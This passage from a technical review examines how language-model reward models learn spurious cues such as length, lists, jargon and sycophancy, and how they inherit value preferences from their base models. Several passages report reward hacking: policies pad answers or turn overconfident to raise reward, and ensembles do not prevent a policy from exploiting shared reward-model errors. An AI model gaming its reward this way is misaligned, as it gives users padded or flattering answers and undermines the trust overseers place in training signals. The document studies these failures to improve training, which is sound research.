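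The formula for one training step with a fixed network, Δr = ηg × h · (h₁ − h₂), contains both conditions. Suppose the hidden state has two coordinates, (correctness, length), and the chosen response in a training pair is both correct and much longer, so h₁ − h₂ = (1, 2). Before scaling by ηg, the step raises the score of a short correct answer, (1, 0), by 1 and that of a long wrong answer, (0, 2), by 4, even if the annotator cared only about correctness.

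Real datasets also contain pairs in which the better answer is shorter, with a difference of (1, −2), so the effect of an average early step depends on the proportion of each kind of pair.

| Pairs in which the better answer is longer | Average difference | Short correct answer | Long wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | (1, 0) | +1 | 0 |
| 60% | (1, 0.4) | +1 | +0.8 |
| 75% | (1, 1) | +1 | +2 |
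| 100% | (1, 2) | +1 | +4 |

The two answers gain equally at 62.5%. If the hidden states encoded length twice as strongly, so that the long answer sat at 4 instead of 2, that point would fall to about 53%. The long answer's gain grows with the square of its length coordinate, because length enters through both the training difference and the new text. A strongly encoded cue therefore needs much less support from the data.

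With unlimited training on these pairs, the reward model would rely on correctness alone. The max-margin separator for (1, 2) and (1, −2) is (1, 0), which ignores length, and a single pair with a shorter correct answer is enough to produce it. But reward models usually train only briefly, on labels that sometimes conflict, so what they learn depends heavily on how fast training picks up each feature.

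### Extractability and evidence

Earlier work on text classifiers has a name for this ease of reading. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tried to explain why fine-tuned language models often follow crude cues even though their representations contain better information. They compared a target feature, which determines the correct label, with a spurious feature, which often occurs with it. They expected two quantities to determine which feature a model uses.

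- Evidence is the share of training examples in which the spurious feature appears without the target. These examples show the model that the cue alone is not enough.
- Extractability is how easily a model can learn to detect a feature after pretraining. Lovering and colleagues measured it by minimum description length (MDL). They trained classifiers on growing portions of a dataset and added up the bits each one needed to encode the labels of the next portion. A feature that a classifier learns quickly has a low MDL.

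The main predictor was the ratio of the spurious feature's minimum description length (MDL) to the target feature's. A high ratio means the target feature is easy to extract relative to the spurious one.

The first experiment trained a small network, with no pretraining, to classify sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was whether the sequence contained a 2. When the target was whether it contained a 1, which is about as easy to detect, the network stopped making errors once 0.1% of the examples contained a 2 without a 1. When the target was whether the first and last numbers matched, which is much harder to detect (a ratio of about 0.001), the network still made errors even when a large part of the data contradicted the spurious feature.

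They then fine-tuned pretrained models to recognize grammatical sentences, using 20 combinations of target and spurious features. One spurious feature was length, since the grammatical sentences in the training data tended to be longer. For each combination, they recorded the smallest amount of evidence at which the model reached an F-score (a combined measure of precision and recall) above 0.99. The easier the target was to extract relative to the spurious feature, the less evidence the models needed. The rank correlation between the amount of evidence and the MDL ratio was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the target was the easier feature to extract, the models used it even if the training data never separated it from the spurious feature.

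Work on images supports this too. According to *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), Hermann and Lampinen found in 2020 that models given two equally predictive features typically favored the one that was easier to decode linearly before training. Some models even relied on a less predictive feature that was linearly related to the label instead of a more predictive one that was nonlinearly related. Researchers call this preference for easily fitted features simplicity bias. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) found that language models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning also tend to rely on features that are easier to extract.

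A reward model's head is linear, so it can more easily use a feature that lies along one direction of the hidden state. Length and formatting very probably lie along such directions, since a model that predicts the next word has to track whether it is inside a list and how close a response is to its end. The validity of a proof or the accuracy of a date is likely harder to read from a single vector. This plausibly explains why length and formatting are more extractable, but Lovering and colleagues did not measure extractability in reward models. They also trained every layer of their MDL classifiers, so they measured how easily fine-tuning finds a feature, which is not quite the same as how easily a linear head reads it.

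### How strongly the data favor the cues

Preference data is mildly skewed toward longer responses. *Patterning in Practice* cites early work on length in reward models by Singhal and colleagues, who found that annotators chose the longer response in 56 to 63% of pairs across open preference datasets. The scores of reward models trained on such data still correlated strongly with length.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork preference collection, which many leading open reward models use. When only one response in a pair contained a list or similar structure, that response was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

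At these rates, many pairs contradict each cue. The longer response loses in 37 to 44% of Singhal and colleagues' pairs. When the target feature was easy to extract, most of Lovering and colleagues' models needed a far smaller share of such counterexamples to learn to use it instead of the cue. If reward models still rely heavily on length, either quality is much harder to extract than length, or the annotators preferred longer responses.

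A small imbalance can also have a large effect on rankings. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a cue with a 65.5% selection rate that is independent of other features adds log(0.655/0.345), or 0.64, to a response's score. The same calculation gives 0.24 to 0.53 for length and 0.18 for jargon. These bonuses are small, but even the smallest decides the ranking whenever two responses are otherwise equal. A reward model can therefore fit a 65% tendency accurately and still score the list higher in nearly 100% of the comparisons where nothing else differs. Best-of-n sampling has the same effect because it keeps the top response however narrow the margin.

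### Five cues in people and models

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested this directly. For each of five cues (length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness), they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each to strengthen the cue. Rewriting can introduce other changes, so they had GPT-4o rewrite the result again to remove the cue, and compared the two rewritten versions. Three people judged each pair by majority vote. The researchers then scored the same pairs with four reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the Skywork data.

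The reward models preferred the more structured response in 89.5% of pairs and the more verbose one in 60.1%. Averaged over all five cues, reward models and humans differed by 20.5 percentage points in how often they preferred the response with the stronger cue. The models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. The conflict rate was over 50% for vagueness and jargon, and about 15% for structure.

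The conflict rate reflects both bias and noise. If people had no preference between two versions and voted almost at random, even an ideal model would disagree with them about half the time. The 20.5-point gap measures bias better because random disagreement would largely cancel out.

The correlations are harder to explain as noise. Across the five cues, the average correlation between the strength of the cue and the choice was +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the cues as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences than of people's, but this understates the problem because people slightly disliked the cues that the model rewarded on these pairs.

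Three commercial language models used as judges preferred the sycophantic version in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. This kind of bias therefore does not require a reward head, although the commercial models had probably been through preference training too.

Bharadwaj and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues' *From Lists to Emojis* (2025), which found that preference models also widely favor lists, emojis and similar style markers, and that alignment training easily amplifies these preferences.

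### Style against substance on RM-Bench

Unlike the tests above, where nothing competes with the cue, RM-Bench sets the cue against correctness. A language model produced the two plainer styles by rewriting the detailed Markdown responses. The nine pairings of styles fall into three groups.

| Right answer | Wrong answer: concise | Wrong answer: detailed | Wrong answer: detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
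| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A model that judged only correctness would score about the same on the Easy, Normal and Hard groups. *Patterning in Practice* gives a recent baseline, a reward model trained from Google's Gemma 2 9B Instruct on the Skywork data. Averaged over five training runs, it scored 87.6% on Easy, 70.6% on Normal and 42.4% on Hard, where style favors the wrong answer and the model picked that answer more often than not.

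Log-odds allow a rough comparison between the effects of style and correctness. When the styles match, an accuracy of 70.6% corresponds to log-odds of 0.88 in favor of the correct answer. Favorable style adds 1.08 to this, and unfavorable style subtracts 1.18, so by this measure style influences the model's choice more than correctness does. Differences in the quality of the rewrites may account for some of the effect, since a concise answer can lose a useful step of reasoning and still be the correct one of the two.

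### Cues found automatically in RewardBench 2

Researchers chose all of these cues in advance, so they may have missed others. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes an automatic search for cues. A language model reads unlabeled examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for a text. Statistical tests then keep only the patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and replicate in another.

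They ran the search on RewardBench 2 and measured each pattern by its odds ratio, the odds of a label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. With an odds ratio of 2, a label that has a 50% chance without the pattern has a 67% chance with it.

- In the Focus subset, which tests whether an answer stays on topic, nine of the ten strongest patterns concerned properties such as length and formatting instead of particular words, and they marked the rejected responses.
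- In Safety, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161.
- In Ties, whose construction is meant to be neutral between labels, length still had an odds ratio of 2.0.
- In Math the strongest cue was a teacherly opening, and in Factuality it was Markdown headers.
- In the subset on precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns survived the tests.

The Safety figure is probably weak evidence about spurious cues, because a refusal is the right response to many dangerous requests and the subset is partly meant to measure refusal language. Ravuru and Srivastava make the same point about sentiment classification, where words such as "wonderful" correlate with positive reviews for good reason. The Focus result matters more for interpreting benchmark scores, because a reward model that favors long, heavily formatted answers loses points on that subset. The same bias can lower a score on one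 subset and raise it on another, and the average may hide the bias.

Ravuru and Srivastava did not test whether any reward model uses these patterns, but they did test text classifiers, by editing a pattern out of an example and checking whether the prediction changed. One pattern had an odds ratio of 10 in the training data, yet neither of the two classifiers relied on it. A strong association in the data is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned it.

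### Do the pretrained features make the difference?

The reward-model experiments above show that the data favor certain cues and that trained models respond to them. They do not directly test whether pretrained features help determine which cues a model learns. That claim rests mainly on the fixed-network algebra and on results from classifiers. A direct test would involve altering the base model so that length is harder to read from its representations, training on the same comparisons, and measuring whether reliance on length falls.

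Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations don't establish a cause, and suggest first training a model on an intermediate task to make a chosen feature easier to extract. They also cite concurrent work by Warstadt and colleagues, who varied the amount of RoBERTa's pretraining data to see when it shifts from surface features to linguistic ones.

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, which have similar designs but different pretraining, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Of ten patterns associated with the labels, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. On a test that penalizes judging by shared words alone, BERT scored about 52% and RoBERTa 74%. Since the fine-tuning data were identical, the difference must come from the base models.

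But better pretraining did not reduce reliance on every cue. In toxic comment detection, where mentions of demographic groups serve as the cue, RoBERTa's accuracy on its worst group was 55.7%, slightly below BERT's 59.0%. And because the comparison covers only two models, whose pretraining differs in many ways, we can't tell which features of pretraining were responsible.

There is also evidence that the data matter more than the particular base model. *Patterning in Practice* reduces reliance on style by reweighting each training pair. These weights, calculated with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, also worked for the 2- and 27-billion-parameter versions, and partly for Llama 3.1 8B. Different models therefore seem to learn the same bias from the same pairs. Pretrained features may still play a role, because length may be easy to read from the representations of all these models.

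### Why more data of the same kind does not help

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) analyze how a spurious cue keeps its weight even with unlimited training data in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*. They study DPO with a log-linear policy, which scores a response by a weighted sum of fixed features. DPO then reduces to logistic regression on feature differences, so the same algebra applies to a linear reward head on a frozen network.

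They split the features into causal ones, which determine quality, and spurious ones, which do not. To obtain an exact solution, they assume that the score gaps stay small, so that a straight line can replace the sigmoid. With one feature of each kind, the solution for the spurious weight is

θₛ = (2/β) × (C μₛ − K μ꜀) / (C S − K²)

Here μ꜀ and μₛ are the average differences between chosen and rejected responses in the causal and spurious features, C and S are the averages of the squared differences, and K is the average of their product. In the formula, a spurious cue can get a nonzero weight in two ways. The first is mean bias, where chosen responses have more of the cue on average. Training picks this up from the first step. The second is leakage, where the size of the cue varies with the quality gap, even if the cue has no average bias.

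The table illustrates both routes using the coordinates (correctness, length). In each row, the listed differences are equally common, and the weights omit the factor 2/β. The last column gives the weights when correctness can vary by degrees and half of the training pairs are ties, which are explained below.

| Training differences | Average difference | Final weights | Final weights with ties |
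|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), (1, −2), (0, 2) | (0.67, 0.67) | (1, 0.17) | (1, 0.08) |
| (3, 1), (1, −1) | (2, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.42, −0.08) |
| (1, 2), (1, 2), (1, 2), (1, −2) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The first row shows only mean bias. It includes pairs of equal quality in which the annotator chose the longer answer, so length gets a positive weight. The second row shows only leakage. Chosen answers are not longer on average than rejected ones, but they are longer where the quality gap is large. Length gets a negative weight because the linearized loss pushes every pair toward the same score gap, and penalizing length evens out the gaps.

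In the third row, the better answer is longer three times out of four, yet the final weight on length is zero because the two routes cancel exactly. Moya and colleagues' theorem allows such cases, since they claim only that the weight is "generically" nonzero. This matters for reward models because if annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and depend on quality alone, and the features capture quality fully, logistic regression with enough data gives length no weight. Length keeps a weight only if the annotators or the data collection favored it, or if the hidden states capture quality incompletely and length supplies some of the missing information. Pretrained features would matter in the second case.

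Once a reward model gives weight to a cue such as length, the harm depends on how the data change between training and use. If better responses are longer by the same average amount in use as in training, the cue does no damage. If that difference shrinks or reverses, accuracy falls in proportion to the weight. Moya and colleagues divide the resulting loss into an estimation error, which vanishes as the dataset grows, and a shift error, which remains because more comparisons from the same source only make the estimate of the same misleading pattern more precise.

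### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues' remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in the spurious cue. They assign the winner at random, so the cue doesn't predict which response wins. Ties add nothing to μ꜀, μₛ, C or K, so mixing them in shrinks those averages. They do add to S, the average squared difference in the cue, so S grows relative to the others, which raises the relative penalty on any weight given to the cue. In the first row of the table, ties with length differences of 2 and −2 keep S at 4 while C and both average differences fall by half. This halves the weight on length and leaves the weight on correctness unchanged. The random labels are essential because always marking the same side as the winner would introduce a new bias.

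The largest test of the method uses artificial choices between two hotels. Price, distance and rating determine which hotel is better. Building age, renovation year, chain tier, lobby size and number of employees don't affect which is better, but they correlate with quality in the training data. The researchers' own post, *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better*, identifies the model as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

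| Training data | Same correlation as in training | Correlation suppressed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Ties don't reduce accuracy on familiar data, and they recover 22.5 points when the correlation reverses. The model scores higher when the correlation is reversed than when it is suppressed, which is odd because a model that still relied slightly on the cues should do worse when they point the wrong way. Ties may have pushed the weights past zero, or the two test sets may differ in difficulty. In a smaller experiment with a neural network whose inputs mixed the causal and spurious features together, ties raised accuracy under reversed correlations from about 25% to about 70%.

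Both experiments use DPO and artificial cues, so they don't measure how much ties would reduce a reward model's reliance on length. Ties are also much easier to construct for hotels, whose quality the researchers define, than for open-ended answers. Near-ties have a similar effect in theory, but Moya and colleagues consider constructing them systematically at scale an open problem. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) addresses how to choose which ties to train on when the budget is limited. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) applies the same analysis to factual accuracy and writing style, and adds that canceling the mean bias does not remove leakage.

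### When length is a sign of quality

Length is not always a spurious cue, although the discussion above assumes it is. A longer answer may be more complete, and a list may be easier to use. Moya and colleagues assume that changing a spurious feature while holding quality fixed leaves human preferences unchanged. Lists don't meet that condition in Bharadwaj and colleagues' data. The reward models chose the structured version in 89.5% of pairs and disagreed with people in only about 15%, so people must have chosen it in at least roughly three quarters of pairs. For these questions, a preference for lists mostly matches what people like. Jargon and vagueness are stronger candidates for spurious cues, because models and people often disagreed about them.

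Length is harder to classify because it is difficult to change without also changing the content. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example, the verbose answer about exercise adds a recommended duration and a detail about stress hormones. A reader could reasonably prefer it for that information.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many reward functions fit the same preference comparisons. If longer answers are usually better, a function that rewards length can be indistinguishable from one that rewards completeness, however much data there is. They also show that correcting for length can do harm. In reinforcement learning with a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy, they subtracted a penalty for each token from the reward model's score. The responses became shorter, as intended, but also more overconfident, and accuracy fell on TriviaQA, a test of open-ended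 factual questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and factual accuracy stayed at the level of the original model.

Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as the policy switching from length to confidence to gain reward. Alternatively, the shorter answers may have left out reasoning or qualifications that had helped the model answer correctly. In either case, response length was connected to something useful.

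Giving length some weight is justified when the hidden states don't show which of two answers is correct and longer answers in the training data are usually better. Length is then useful evidence, and a model that didn't use it would make more errors on similar data. But length is reliable evidence only while the writer has no incentive to pad answers. Best-of-n sampling and RLHF create that incentive, because a policy can lengthen an answer far more easily than it can make it correct.

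## Preferences that reward models inherit from their base model

Two reward models trained on the same comparisons with the same settings can still rank responses differently if they started from different base models. On questions without a correct answer, this can look like a difference in values. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that reward models built on Meta's Llama 3 tend to favor words about individual achievement, while those built on Google's Gemma 2 tend to favor words about relationships. They traced the difference to the base models and measured how much of it preference training removes.

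### Scoring every one-token answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had developed the method behind this finding, exhaustive token search:

1. Choose a question that one word can answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"
2. Give the reward model a single token from its vocabulary as the response and record the score.
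3. Repeat this for every token, about 128,000 for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma 2.
4. Sort the tokens by score.

The search doesn't depend on sampling, so it is certain to find the highest- and lowest-scoring responses of that length. It also covers word fragments, emoji and pieces of code.

The 2025 study applied the search to ten reward models from the upper part of the RewardBench leaderboard. Six were built on versions of Llama 3 and four on Gemma 2, with sizes from 2 to 27 billion parameters. Two of the smallest were GRM models from the same developer. The one based on Gemma gave its highest score to "LOVE" and also scored "wonder" and "hope" highly. The one based on Llama gave its highest score to "freedom" and ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" well above most other words.

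The bottom of the two lists differed even more. The Gemma model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of code. The 2025 study suggested that harmlessness training had affected one model more strongly and helpfulness training the other. But according to the 2026 paper, the two models were trained on the same preference data, so the base models are a more likely source of the difference.

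Across all ten models, the statistical evidence was weaker. Whether two reward models shared a base model accounted for 27% of the variation in how similarly they ranked tokens. When Christian and colleagues added leaderboard position to the analysis, the base model's coefficient was only 0.05, compared with 0.69 for position, and its effect was no longer significant at the 5% level. But the three highest-ranked models all used the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, so the analysis could not separate the influence of the base model from that of leaderboard position in this set of ten.

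### Agency and communion

The 2026 study therefore looked for a specific difference. Psychologists often sort human concerns into agency, which covers individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and communion, which covers relationships with others (love, family, friendship). A published dictionary lists words for each, partly as stems such as "achiev*". Christian and colleagues completed the stems by hand, because automatic completion produced errors such as "winter" for "win*". They then tested the reward models on the nouns from the resulting list. The paper reports 263 nouns in its main text but 162 in an appendix.

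They also wrote 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. Each half combines three adjectives (such as "best" and "greatest"), three scopes ("ever", "in the world" and "of all time") and three ways of requesting a one-word answer. For every reward model and prompt, they ranked the words by score and took the median rank of the agency words and of the communion words.

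When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the question was about the worst thing. This rules out the simpler explanation that each family gives certain words high scores whatever the question.

The differences have a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, so the two families' averages are about 0.4 standard deviations apart and their results overlap a lot. If the ranks were normally distributed, a random result from the family with the stronger preference would exceed one from the other family about 61% of the time.

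The gap is clearer among the ten highest-scoring tokens in the full ranking. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words there, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. The Llama-based models therefore favor agency only relative to the Gemma-based models. Christian and colleagues argue that these differences would carry over to a policy, since reinforcement learning favors the highest-scoring responses, but they did not train a policy to check.

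In a repeat of the test with 2,040 words for five moral concerns, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher for positive questions, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed for negative questions. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may reflect how each family scores those words in general and are weaker evidence of a difference in values.

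### The same difference in the base models

If reward models inherit these preferences, the base models should have them before any reward training. Christian and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B the same questions and ranked 82 nouns that are single tokens in both vocabularies by their probability as the answer. The same pattern, including the reversal for negative questions, appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the purely pretrained models, so at least part of the difference predates instruction tuning.

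They then compared the two models across the whole vocabulary by treating Llama as if it had been trained from Gemma. This makes the pair an implicit reward model, with Gemma as the reference. If a token has probability p under Gemma and q under Llama, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama is log(q/p), up to a constant.

The plain logarithm gives large values to tokens that neither model would ever produce. The researchers therefore weighted it by the token's average probability:

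score = ½(p + q) × log(q/p)

If p is one in a trillion and q is one in a billion, the logarithm of q/p is 6.9, but the weighted score is almost zero. If p is 0.05 and q is 0.4, the logarithm is only 2.1, but the score is 0.47. To check the measure, they fine-tuned Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". When they compared this version with the original, those ten words had the ten highest scores.

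In the comparison of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" had the highest score among more than 85,000 shared tokens. "Love" had the second lowest, just above a Markdown formatting mark. The table compares the same Llama model with three sizes of Gemma.

| Gemma model | Score for "Freedom" | Score for "Love" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.50 | −0.39 | 0.89 |
| 9B | 0.83 | −0.62 | 1.45 |
| 27B | 1.29 | −0.64 | 1.94 |

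Christian and colleagues compared all 21 pairings of three Gemma models with seven Llama models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pairing. The gap was wider for larger Gemma models and, with one exception, for larger Llama models.

The growth may occur because larger models put more probability on their top answer, not because they hold stronger values. Suppose Llama gives "Freedom" a probability of 30%. If Gemma's probability for it falls from 1% to 0.01%, the score rises from 0.53 to 1.20, even though Gemma would rarely give that answer in either case. The comparison also involves language models, so it does not establish that the gap between reward models grows in the same way.

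### How much preference training removes

The ten public reward models differed in size, training data and method as well as base model. To isolate the base model's effect, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. They trained them with LoRA and the Bradley-Terry loss, using identical settings and two passes through the data. They trained one pair on about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork collection and others on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback. They saved each model every 1,000 steps and repeated the token search.

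On the Skywork data, the gap was widest at the first checkpoint, after each model had processed about 16,000 comparisons. It narrowed over the first four checkpoints and then stabilized without closing. The models moved toward each other. Gemma's scores rose for agency words such as "choice" and fell for communion words such as "neighbors", while Llama's rose for "families" and "marriages" and fell for "accuracy".

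The ranking of the whole vocabulary settled over a similar period. At step 4,000 of 9,578, its correlation with the final ranking (Kendall's τ) was already about 0.75 for Llama and 0.85 for Gemma. The value gap may therefore have stopped shrinking because later training changed single-token rankings less in general, not because anything protected these particular preferences.

| Base models compared | Preference pairs | Gap after training |
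|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 77,000 | Remains, smaller with more data |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | Mostly overcome |
| Qwen and either of the others | 106,000 | Remains |
| Llama and Gemma, trained as GRM models | More than 630,000 | Large |

The researchers estimate from these runs that mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Whether the pairs came from Skywork or Unified-Feedback mattered little. The estimate is rough because it rests on a handful of training runs and on answers to one question, about the greatest thing ever.

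It also doesn't apply to every base model. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B Instruct favored communion even more than the Gemma-based one. Its gap to the other models did not narrow during training on Skywork and may have widened slightly. Christian and colleagues cite concurrent work by Murthy and colleagues (2026), which reports a similar pattern for value trade-offs during RLHF. The gaps between base models were largest at the start, then narrowed but did not fully close.

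All of these measurements compare models with each other, not with people. Even when the gap closes and the two models agree, their shared ranking could be far from what most people would choose.

### How a random reward head can inherit a preference

This inheritance is puzzling at first, because a randomly initialized reward head replaces the layer that produces the base model's word probabilities. The head has no built-in preference for likely words, since swapping the chosen and rejected labels would teach it the opposite ranking.

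The fixed-network formula from earlier, in which a training step changes a new text's score by ηg × h · (h₁ − h₂), suggests an explanation. Suppose one direction in the hidden states encodes how well a response fits its question, and chosen responses are usually further along it than rejected ones. If Llama's hidden states place "freedom" at 0.9 in this direction and "love" at 0.7, while Gemma's place them the other way round, the same comparison will raise the score of "freedom" more in the Llama-based reward model and the score of "love" more in the Gemma-based one. Both reward models would learn to reward fitting answers, but which answers fit best would depend on the base model's representations. Christian and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they leave how the values pass from base model to reward model to future work.

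Experiments from 2023 in *Generalization Analogies* partly support the idea that reward models inherit preferences from their base model. After training on Python problems, a 30-billion-parameter reward model ranked answers about US history with 84% accuracy. On prompts written to test whether the reward models had learned to judge instruction-following, they preferred accurate, helpful answers even when the instructions explicitly requested inaccurate ones, and they favored common human misconceptions. The paper concludes that they had instead learned to recognize a persona typical of internet text.

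It then compared the reward model with a rule that always picks the response that is more predictable under the base model. The reward model agreed with this rule on 70% of the test examples but chose the correct response on only 66%. The agreement between the reward model's mistakes and the rule's mistakes grew with model size.

The paper considers two explanations:

- Predictability could be a spurious cue in the training data, where the rule picked the right response 67 to 78% of the time on average. Reward models trained where the rule works best should then make the mistakes most like the rule's, but the correlation was only 0.2.
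- Pretraining could make some features easier to learn because they are common in its text, such as the helpful and agreeable tone of certain writers. Predictable responses would then score well because they tend to have these features. The paper calls the evidence for this weak.

The second explanation fits the argument about extractability, with a persona in place of length as the easily read feature.

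A preference for common words is another sign of the base model's influence. In the 2025 study, all ten reward models scored more common English words significantly higher when the question asked for the "best" thing, as did eight for the "greatest" and seven for the "worst". Christian and colleagues suspect that the base models' word probabilities affect the scores. But positive words are also more common in English. After the researchers controlled for each word's emotional tone, the effect was significant in only two models for "best" and five for "greatest", but in eight for "worst".

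### A possible cost of preserving features

GRM's text loss helps preserve pretrained features. If these include the base model's values, those values could survive preference training. Consistent with this, a large gap remained between GRM models after more than 630,000 comparisons, while about 100,000 removed most of the difference between the ordinary reward models.

Christian and colleagues call this explanation conceivable and say it needs a targeted experiment. The GRM models differed in more than their regularizer, because another team trained them on a different mixture of data and then on Skywork with the ordinary loss. Nobody trained matching models on the same mixture without the regularizer, so the gap might have remained without it too. A direct test would be to train Llama- and Gemma-based models on identical data, vary only the weight of GRM's text loss, and measure the value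 gap and accuracy on unfamiliar prompts.

If the explanation is correct, other methods that keep the network close to its starting point have the same trade-off. Freezing the network would be the extreme case, because the hidden states would keep everything the base model encodes. The trade-off would not be absolute, because the head can learn to ignore a feature in the hidden states if the comparisons include pairs in which that feature favors the rejected response.

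The study's use of one-word answers also limits what it shows about this trade-off. Preference data mostly contain full responses, so training may correct a model's judgment of long answers well before it changes how the model ranks "love" and "freedom". The 2025 study found similar patterns in longer sequences of tokens that an automated search had optimized for high or low scores, but these are not ordinary answers either. Agency and communion are also only two of many dimensions of value, and the researchers expect that correcting several at once could take more data.

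### A lean toward the base model's own responses

Reward models also slightly favor text written by the model they started from. Researchers had already found this tendency in language models used as judges, and Malik and colleagues looked for it in reward models. They collected eight language models' responses to 977 prompts and scored them with reward models built on Llama, Qwen and Tulu, a family of open models that the Allen Institute for AI trained from Llama.

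Malik and colleagues compared how different reward models ranked the same responses, because a model's responses might score well simply because they are good. They used each response's rank among the eight for its prompt, since raw scores from different reward models are not comparable. Reward models built on Tulu ranked Tulu's responses higher than the other reward models did, and the same held for Llama and Qwen. The researchers describe the effect as slight but statistically significant.

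The preference data contributed to the reward models' lean toward their base model. Reward models trained on Tulu's preference data, which include responses from a Tulu model, favored Tulu's responses more than reward models trained on Skywork's data did. But the lean remained in comparisons between reward models trained on the same data.

Pretraining can't explain all of these inherited preferences. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct come from the same pretrained Llama network and differ only in their later training on instructions and preferences, yet reward models built on the two families each lean toward their own. The split between agency and communion, by contrast, was already present in the purely pretrained models.

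This preference matters most when a reward model compares responses from different language models, as in many benchmarks. In best-of-n sampling from one policy, adding the same bonus to every response does not change which one is selected. The preference could still affect the selection if it favors the policy's most typical responses over its unusual ones, but the test did not measure this.

Shared ancestry between the policy and the reward model can also be useful. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train Tulu 3 8B SFT against 17 reward models. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The table shows three of the reward models and the average score on seven tasks when each one picked the best of 16 responses.

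| Reward model's starting point | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |

The reward model built on Llama Instruct has the highest benchmark score and is the best at picking among responses from the unmodified Tulu policy, but using it to train the policy brings almost no improvement. Since it can judge Tulu's initial responses, its problem seems to arise as the policy changes. The last row suggests that PPO also works less well when the reward model has not trained on the kind of prompts used in reinforcement learning.

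These results give developers a reason to start the reward model and the policy from the same model, but then both can carry the same inherited preferences. The formula given earlier for the best policy multiplies the starting policy's probability of each response by a factor that depends on the reward. If the starting policy is twice as likely to say "freedom" as "love", and the reward difference contributes another factor of two, the trained policy will be four times as likely to say "freedom". Christian and colleagues make the general point that correcting for the starting policy's bias solves only half of the problem, because the reward model has its own bias.

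### Ensembles with a shared base

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines the results, for example by taking the average or the lowest score. It works best when the members make different mistakes. If every member's error has the same variance and the correlation between any two members' errors is ρ, averaging M members leaves this share of the variance:

ρ + (1 − ρ)/M

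| Correlation between errors | 3 members | 5 members | Unlimited members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 47% | 36% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 60% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 87% | 84% | 80% |

Adding more reward models to an ensemble can't remove the part of the error that they share. If they all inherit the same preference from one base model, averaging their scores preserves it, and the lowest score can still be too high. Developers can use disagreement between the models as a sign of uncertainty, but it will not reveal this problem.

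Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much the members of a reward model ensemble need to differ. In some ensembles, the members differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, which determines details such as the head's starting values and the order of the examples. In others, the members were also pretrained separately with different seeds. Both kinds did better than a single reward model, and the ensembles with different pretraining seeds generalized better than those without. This is some of the most direct evidence that pretraining affects how a reward model generalizes, because changing only the pretraining seed made the members' errors more varied.

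Even these ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in the reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues found several kinds of error that all the members shared. Members with different pretraining seeds still train on the same preference data, so they can still all learn the same misleading cue from it.

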